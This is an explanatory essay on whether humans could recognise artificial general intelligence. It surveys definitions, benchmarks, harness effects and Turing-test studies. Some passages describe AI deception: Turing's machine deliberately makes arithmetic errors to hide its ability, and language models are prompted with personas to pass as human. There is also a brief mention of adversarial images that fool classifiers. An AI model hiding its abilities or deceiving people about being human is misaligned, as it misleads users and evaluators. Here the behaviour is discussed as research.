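# Whether humans could recognise artificial general intelligence

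## What it would take to recognise artificial general intelligence

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, test or threshold for it.

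Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine able to do or learn a very wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks and on how well the machine must do them. People usually contrast AGI with narrow systems such as chess programs, which beat every human at one thing and can do nothing else. People have mostly judged machines by giving them tasks whose answers people already know. That works as long as the judge is competent at the task and can perceive whatever the machine is responding to. It is much less clear that people could recognise general intelligence in a machine whose abilities exceed theirs, or in one that perceives and acts on things they cannot. The answer also depends heavily on what "recognise" means.

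The question is only about what a machine can do. Whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question, though popular discussion often mixes the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul. But an examiner can establish that a machine is able to learn an unfamiliar game without knowing whether it feels anything. Showing that a machine has an ability also does not show that it is conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) allow that intelligence may go together with sentience in familiar creatures, but warn that it might not in machines that work very differently from us.

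### How a test works

In AI, a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and often accepts images as input. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The *examiner* is the person or group that sets a test, grades it and interprets the result. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a test item, known independently of the system being tested.

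*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a benchmark of questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One item is a picture of coffee mugs with a request to count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is 4. The model receives the picture and the question and writes an answer. A second model is then given the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and outputs yes or no.

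Setting the questions takes longer than grading the answers. The researchers wrote each question to target a single skill, such as counting objects, and kept it only if at least one of five current models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question to guard against a model succeeding through lucky wording. Four people who had not seen the question answered it independently, with pen and paper and no software. Of the 315 questions that had a full set of variants, the researchers dropped 64 because fewer than three of the four people got them right. An audit of the remaining 251 removed another 115 because the wording or picture was ambiguous, a variant had changed the task, the automatic grader had trouble, or the ground truth was wrong. That left 136 questions, each with three variants, for a total of 544 items.

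The examiners threw out nearly half of the questions that most people could answer. They could do this because anyone who looks carefully at a picture of mugs can see whether the answer key is right. Examiners cannot check the key this way when none of them can answer the question.

A test also measures *performance*, which is what a system does under that test's conditions. Its *ability* is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Even the same set of answers can produce different scores, depending on the measure. Kelly and colleagues ran each item six times per model. Suppose a model counts the mugs correctly in five of the six runs. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes at least one correct answer, so the model scores 100% on the measure "right at least once in four tries". Only five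 of the 15 choices leave out the mistake, so it scores 33% on the measure "right four times out of four".

Models sometimes fail at tasks they can do. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they answered a question and its three variants correctly on all four tries at each only about 86% of the time. An examiner who saw a model miscount mugs once, and concluded that it couldn't count them, might be missing an ability that is there. This error is a *false negative*. Crediting a system with an ability it lacks is a *false positive*.

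The last piece of vocabulary is the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. Its effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so that a player has to work out the goal as well as the moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. With both set to the maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the other, where its best result at any setting was 99.9%. At low effort the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model and the games were the same throughout, and an examiner who had only the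 17.5% would have formed a badly mistaken view of what Astra can do. (The scores have since moved on: by mid-November 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.)

In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards body NIST, described consistent methods for making such evaluations valid and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

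### Four tasks under one word

"Recognising AGI" covers four tasks: defining it, detecting it in a given system, dating its arrival, and getting others to agree. Succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at the others. For example, everyone who meets a five-year-old can detect that she talks, and they all agree that she does. But her parents cannot name the day she began, and they would struggle to define talking precisely enough to say whether her babble at eleven months counted.

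Having a definition of AGI and a test for it may not settle whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also has a test, ARC-AGI-3, and a human standard for comparison. Before launching the test, it had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among those who finished. Astra, on the more generous harness, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI.

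When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, so it has not changed its standard in response to the result. Its caution is reasonable because the definition covers any skill that a human can acquire, whereas the games have fixed rules and closed goals. A system could master all of them and still fail at open-ended work. ARC Prize's definition is clear, but the excellent result on its benchmark does not yet show that a system meets it.

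OpenAI's own definition of AGI is even less specific. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI describes AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman left it to others to decide whether Astra qualifies. The definition includes no list of tasks or required level of performance, so it is hard to say what result would count against the claim that AGI has arrived.

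Recognising AGI also requires judging one system at a time. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. The AGI Society sensibly concludes that no single system necessarily has all the abilities that several systems show together. A developer's combined output may therefore be more general than any of the systems that produced it.

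Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Every creature and machine has some of this capacity and none has all of it, and there is no neutral way to weigh the many kinds of goal and environment against each other, so they conclude that no single scale or definitive threshold exists. If they are right, even an examiner who knew everything about every model ever built would have to choose a threshold before she could date the arrival of AGI.

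People draw the line for AGI in different places. Huang declared twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived, in March because of popular AI agents and in September because of Astra, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI's arrival to the early language models, a view he set out with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in a 2023 essay.

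Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He and Agüera y Arcas might well predict the same behaviour from Astra on any task. If so, more testing would not settle their disagreement, which is about which abilities the term "AGI" requires. Testing helps when people share a definition but disagree about a system. Brockman and Huang agreed without a shared test, so people can agree even when nobody has shown that detection succeeded.

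### Lacking the skill and lacking the access

Even if the definition of artificial general intelligence were settled, an examiner could still fail to recognise it because she lacks the skill to judge what she sees or access to what the system perceives. Either problem can occur without the other.

A novice watching a chess grandmaster lacks only the skill to judge the play. He can see the whole board, knows the rules and can replay every move, but he cannot tell why a quiet bishop retreat was strong. He may dismiss it as a wasted move (a false negative) or admire a showy sacrifice that loses the game (a false positive). Most readers of a long mathematical proof are in the same position. They can see every line but cannot tell whether the argument works or whether its central idea is a good one.

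A hunting bat uses sonar to locate insects, sending out calls that are mostly too high for human ears and listening for the echoes. Catching a moth is easy to understand, and anyone can tell whether the bat has succeeded. But a person standing in the dark without instruments hears almost nothing of the signal that guides the bat. If she did not know about sonar, she might put the catch down to luck or wrongly credit the bat with exceptional eyesight.

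Researchers have found ways to alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, confidently gives it a wrong label. Critics took such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing of what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond by citing a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments indicated that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image data that people cannot see. A human examiner has the skill to tell a strawberry from a poodle, but she cannot see these features. The classifiers' labels are still wrong, but the study weakens the inference from a baffling mistake to an absence of any ability. The same caution applies to other systems that respond to things their examiners cannot perceive.

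The remedies also differ. Chess lessons, a stronger player's help or a program that checks the moves would help the novice, but better eyesight would not. No amount of study will let a person hear ultrasound, but an electronic detector can lower the bat's calls into the audible range. The listener may then have the novice's problem, because someone hearing the clicks for the first time doesn't know how to interpret them. A machine could also present both obstacles at once, for example by using sensor readings that no person can perceive to draw conclusions that no expert can follow.

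A harder case may be internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates these from abilities that exceed ours but remain recognisable, such as better planning or better science. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside a language model, measure when it is active, alter it and watch the model's behaviour change, yet still be unable to say what it distinguishes. It is not obvious that any training could give them that understanding. The argument for taking this seriously is partly mathematical, because in an idealised model the internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions to pick them out. This leaves room for such distinctions but does not establish that any trained model uses one, which the paper treats as a question for experiment.

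## What counts as general intelligence in a machine

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" among computer scientists from 2001, used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Later definitions differ on both points, so an examiner using one could spend years collecting evidence that an examiner using another would consider irrelevant.

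### Jobs, levels and test batteries

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is more definite than the company's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", because it names a class of tasks. An examiner would list the work that people pay for, weight it by value, and test whether the system does most of it better than people, with little supervision. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a narrower economic test of whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

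Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once somebody puts it to work. A machine might be able to do a radiologist's job years before the law allowed a hospital to use it, and in their view the ability should be enough. OpenAI's own focus has also shifted somewhat. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

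Morris and colleagues, who work at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, offer a scheme with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English competes only with that of literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. The levels run as follows:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
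- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

To earn one of these AGI ratings, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". Those models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks below that level.

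The scheme specifies exactly how well a system must perform but is vague about which tasks it must perform. It has no list of tasks, and its inventors decline to say what share of them a system must pass, except that the share will be very high and probably below 100%. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because the examiner only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme classes systems as either "narrow" or "general", with nothing in between. They propose five grades of generality instead, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters.

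Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a later Google DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg, supplied more of the missing content in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. The examiner gives the system several unpublished tasks for each faculty, gives people the same tasks under the same conditions, and calculates the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

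The two schemes also use different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. A system that programs better than 95% of the public but worse than most programmers would look outstanding under the newer scheme and fall short of Competent under the older one.

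Burnell and colleagues say that a system which lagged behind people in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence. But they say a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would still need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. In March 2026 the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition also had large gaps, so nobody could yet draw up a complete profile.

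*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with a single score. Its tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The project page lists no newer models, so the published scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals.

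| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever its total score. This problem does not arise at the 100% threshold, which a system can reach only with full marks in every ability. Below the threshold, however, the total is a poor guide. A system that is slightly weak at everything could score 90%, but so could one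 that is perfect in nine abilities and unable to remember anything new.

### Learning instead of skill

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his point, a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data without giving it any general capacity to reason. ARC Prize's current definition, the ability to acquire any skill that a human can as efficiently as a human can, follows from this. An examiner using this definition would watch the learning as well as the result. If two systems learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs ten attempts and the other ten million, the first did better. The examiner must also know what each system was exposed to beforehand, because one that had practised a similar game would look like a fast learner.

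Other researchers have also defined AGI in terms of learning. In 2015, Murray Shanahan defined it as an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) defines it as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which includes planning and carrying out useful experiments.

Chollet deliberately chose humans as the reference point and acknowledged that this leaves some tasks out. He used "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for an ability that extends to any task anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

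### The argument that AGI is already here

According to Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that generality is the key property of AGI and that the leading language models of that year already had it. They said these models could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but say that it has to come with adequate performance. In their view, a model that writes code and does mathematics but isn't reliably right is not yet good enough at either for its breadth to make it an AGI.

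A commentary in *Nature* in February 2026, by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, tried to supply both. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, sets out much of their reasoning. The four argue that general intelligence has no exact boundary, though humans clearly have it and a pocket calculator does not. It requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". We credit other people with it based on their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and in their view fairness requires the same standard for machines. Current models perform at the level of human experts in many domains, which is more than we ask of any individual person, so they conclude that we already have machines with general intelligence.

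Much of the commentary answers objections. One objection is that language models act only when prompted. The four reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. Another objection is that models need far more data than children do. The four reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took one year. Here they disagree with Chollet, who could accept that the two masters have equal skill and still say that the faster learner is more intelligent.

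Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, noticed a problem with how the commentary uses its terms. It starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of those tasks involve a body, the commentary calls this an anthropocentric bias and points out that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Perhaps we would, but an alien with no motor control might still not meet the definition. Story has a point, because if human tasks set the standard, there must be a reason to exclude the bodily ones, and if they don't, a machine's success at human tasks is only part of the evidence.

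In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks as if a thinking person wrote it, so he considers it circular to treat that resemblance as evidence of thought. He prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam "behaves as if it knows the law", and to describe what each system does without using the word "intelligence".

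How much Salvaggio's objection weakens the *Nature* argument depends on the task. He grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. For tasks like that, his objection doesn't refute the claim that the machine has the ability, and most definitions of AGI concern only ability. The objection is stronger when the only evidence is that the words sound right, as when a model consoles a lonely person.

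### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the whole sequence from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence is a mistake. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. The wider the range of goals and environments in which a system can use information to succeed, the more general its intelligence.
2. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and being good at one kind often indicates little about the others.
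3. There is no definitive way to sort them into types or to weigh the types, so any single score is arbitrary.
4. AI systems differ from humans in construction and history, so their strengths and weaknesses are likely to fall in unfamiliar places.
5. A bizarre failure on an easy task therefore does not show, on its own, that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Nor does success on one type of task, such as an IQ test, show that it has it.

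The result depends mostly on the third step. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 55. If vision counts double, A averages 50 and B about 57. The ranking reverses even though the systems have not changed, and neither weighting is obviously right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not. Even within one subject, a strange system might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider, on whose work they build, warns that people who wait for a machine that behaves just like a person, as a sign that superintelligence is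 coming, may never see one. Today's chatbots already surpass us in some respects and fall short in others, so matching an ordinary human exactly would require making them worse at some things.

One objection comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use that pattern to define a general factor, known as *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* remarks that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without referring to this work. If machines' abilities were also correlated, the choice of weights would hardly affect the ranking. But IQ tests contain only tasks that humans can do, as Chollet has noted, so a common factor among those tasks would reveal little about other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a correlation found in one species need not hold in anything else.

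A better objection starts from Reynolds' question about memory. Some abilities serve almost every goal. A system that cannot retain anything new will fail at any project that depends on remembering last week's work, such as writing a novel, following a diet or fighting a war. By the first step of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own argument, that makes its intelligence much less general. There may be no uniquely correct way to weight abilities, but it would be unreasonable to give memory the same weight as telling strawberries from poodles in doctored photographs. Their view allows for this, since they say only that a failure proves little on its own, and they agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. But the objection does show how an examiner can respond to a strange failure, by finding out what else depends on the ability that failed.

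### Whether humans qualify

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that humans are not fully general intelligences. On his definition, an agent is fully general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and machines can learn some things that no unaided human can. For example, narrow AI systems could already work out passwords from the sound of typing and tell whether someone smokes from a photograph of the back of their eye.

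Human learning also has less exotic limits. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagines a device that scrambles the million or so fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed but random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because it depends on neighbouring points of an image arriving at neighbouring places. Chollet gives the example that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route between towns, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest.

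The conclusion follows from the definition, though few people would accept a definition that demanding. Yampolskiy himself says it makes AGI the same as superintelligence, so "human-level AGI" becomes a contradiction in terms. His more useful point is that people look for intelligence in the domains they understand, like a drunkard who searches for his keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. LeCun similarly argues that we think of ourselves as general because we are general over the things we can grasp, and we cannot imagine the rest. If they are right, a list of tasks drawn up by humans is a sample of human concerns, and adding more items of the same kind would not make it representative of all possible tasks.

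### Three cases

Three cases show how much depends on the definition. The first is a system that is superhuman at most things but fails a puzzle that a child can solve. The second is a system whose skills all lie outside human task lists. It might steer colonies of ocean microbes using chemical traces no person can sense, for many purposes and in thousands of different conditions. It would learn new methods quickly, but could not read, do sums or hold a conversation. The third is a dolphin, which is not artificial but can still show what each definition means by "general intelligence".

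| Definition | Fails a child's puzzle | Skills outside human lists | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Yes | Only if its work became most of what the economy values | No |
| Levels, at Competent or above | Yes, if it can still learn new skills | No, by construction | No |
| Profile of ten faculties | Depends on the rest of that faculty's tasks | Not with the present tasks | Low profile |
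| Ten abilities, 100% needed | No, if the puzzle is among the tasks | No, by construction | No |
| Learning any human skill efficiently | No, if it cannot learn the puzzle | No, by construction | No |
| Sufficient breadth and depth | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Many goals in many environments | Yes, to a high degree | Yes, to a high degree | Yes, to a degree |
| Learning anything learnable | No | No | No |

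A system that fails a puzzle a child can solve could still meet definitions that require most tasks, but not those that require all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability at 10% of the total score, so a system that proves great theorems earns no more for mathematics than a well-educated adult does, and it cannot offset a failure elsewhere. Under ARC Prize's definition, a system that gets the puzzle wrong at first would still meet the standard if it then learned to solve it as quickly as a child does.

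The microbe system, by contrast, has none of the skills that a human can acquire, which are the skills ARC Prize counts, however fast it learns other things. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 0%, because their tests come from human test batteries. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they also leave out six physical or sensory domains of the human theory, which narrows the range of tests further. The levels scheme cannot give the system a percentile, because that requires a population of skilled adults and nobody has this skill. Morris and colleagues do mention non-human skills, such as communicating with animals, but only as skills a Superhuman system might have besides performing a wide range of other tasks.

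The ten faculties come closer to covering the microbe system. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that machines already have some capabilities that humans lack, such as perceiving by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They leave how to include such capabilities to later versions of their framework. Their definitions of learning and memory do not mention any particular sense, so in principle someone could write a memory test that uses chemical traces. Human volunteers would score no better than chance, and the system might beat them all. But the test's writer would have to know that the traces exist and that the system is using them.

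Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition covers the microbe system without adjustment, since it refers only to goals, environments and information. However, it gives an examiner no list of tasks and no passing mark. Hendrycks and colleagues provide both, but the microbes score zero under their definition. An examiner who wants a procedure she can readily carry out will be drawn to definitions that exclude the microbe system, and she may forget that they exclude it.

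A zero like this can hide abilities that the test doesn't measure, as dolphins show. Yampolskiy says that dolphins and people are each general over some domains, and that these sets of domains overlap but each includes some that the other lacks. A dolphin that judged us by our skills in its environment would think poorly of us, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it just as unfair to judge a machine only by tasks and surroundings that suit humans. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly answer that they set out to define human-level AI, with a well-educated adult as the standard. On their scale, a dolphin would probably score a few per cent at most, barely more than an object with no intelligence.

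## What behaviour can and cannot prove

An examiner who has a definition of general intelligence must still work out whether a particular machine meets it, usually from its behaviour alone. The best-known test of this kind is the one the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Critics have since argued that an intelligent machine could fail such a test and that an unintelligent one could pass it. Some computer scientists have gone further, arguing that it may be mathematically impossible to recognise a superintelligent machine.

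### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, sends them typed questions, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now use, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

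Turing wanted to avoid defining the word "think". He said that settling its meaning by ordinary usage would amount to taking an opinion poll. In his test, typed messages hide looks and voices, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for not looking or sounding human. The questions can cover almost any human pursuit, and his own examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

Turing's main defence of judging by behaviour was that we already judge each other this way. Nobody can check from the inside that another person thinks. Someone who insisted on such a check could be sure only of their own thinking, so in practice we keep to what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The *Nature* commentary applies the same argument to language models.

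Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine in the game as they were in the original game, where they had to tell a man from a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the commonly cited pass mark, fooling 30% of interrogators in five minutes, comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

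A machine that is better than people at something has to hide this to pass Turing's test. In one of his examples, a machine asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits half a minute and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine taking the test would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away.

### What happened when people played

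Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. Each took part in eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

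The researchers told some of the language models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A second experiment had 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. For this one, the researchers used GPT-5 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5.

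| System | Instructions | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not in this experiment |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not in this experiment | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | not in this experiment |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | not in this experiment |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
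| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | not in this experiment |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people did. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less Finnish text to learn from. They ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. The interrogators' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. These results show no sign of an advantage for the interrogators, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest one.

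Several language models have now passed a reasonable version of Turing's test, though older models did less well in some versions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player game with no time limit. In September 2026, the AGI Society found no results for GPT-6 Astra itself, only for earlier GPT models.

It is not entirely clear what passing the Turing test shows about a model. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a player was human. Some interrogators judged the chatbot ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Benjamin Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

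In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona and 36% of the time when it was not. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for instructions does not undermine the pass, because every program needs some, and a language model without any would fail simply by admitting that it is an AI. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate people. But the model had the same knowledge and mathematical skill under both sets of instructions, so an examiner who treated the game as a test of general intelligence would have reached opposite verdicts on it.

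The result also depends on the interrogator. People may fail to tell a machine from a person because there is no difference to find, or because they overlook it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected short written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and showed 3,824 people pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. When the machine's answers came from GPT-5, people did only modestly better than guessing. But there were differences that most people missed. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source about 92% of the time, and GPT-5 itself did far better than the people.

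Machines are not better judges in every medium. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time, while the best of nine AI judges was right only 63% of the time. In the Finnish games, people struggled partly because they had an outdated idea of what machines can do. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only two of the 23 assessments that cited it were right, and 15 were wrong.

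### The seagull test

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French imagined an island whose inhabitants have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Two of its philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flying, so they devise a test. They track a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and the machine passes if they can never tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and sparrows would all fail. French argued that Turing's game tests for thinking like a human in the same way that this test checks for flying like a seagull.

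Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. His reply is enough for someone who wants to show that machines can think, because that takes only one success. It is little help to an examiner whose machine has failed, because the machine may still be thinking in a different way.

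French also thought that almost any machine would fail unless it had experienced the world as we do. An interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as a breakfast cereal name, or how well dry leaves would work as a hiding place, and compare the answers with a survey of people. Our answers draw on associations we have built up over a lifetime without noticing. The recent results count against this part of his argument, though not decisively. Language models have picked up many human associations from text alone, but hardly any interrogator has questioned them in French's systematic way. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

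His main point still holds, and it applies even to people. In earlier research of this kind in Finland, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up there found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. This showed that they had trouble imitating one particular group, not that they were less intelligent. A machine that fails to imitate humans may have the same trouble on a larger scale.

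*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) reverses the test by having a language model question another agent and decide whether it is a model of the same type. A human participant would probably reveal herself within a few messages, by typing slowly or by not knowing something. The model would correctly conclude that she was not a model of its type, but it would learn almost nothing about how intelligent she was.

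### How much a failure should count

Some failures are still informative despite French's argument. How much a result should change an examiner's mind depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system has the ability divided by its probability if the system lacks it. The examiner multiplies her previous odds that the system has the ability by this ratio to get her new odds.

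Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a system is generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent systems pass her test 90% of the time while other systems pass 30% of the time. A pass is three times as likely from a generally intelligent system, so her odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Generally intelligent systems fail 10% of the time and other systems 70%, so after a failure her odds fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%.

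Suppose there are 200 systems, half of them general. Ten of the general ones fail and so do 70 of the others. If we know only that a system is among the 80 failures, the chance that it is general is 10 in 80.

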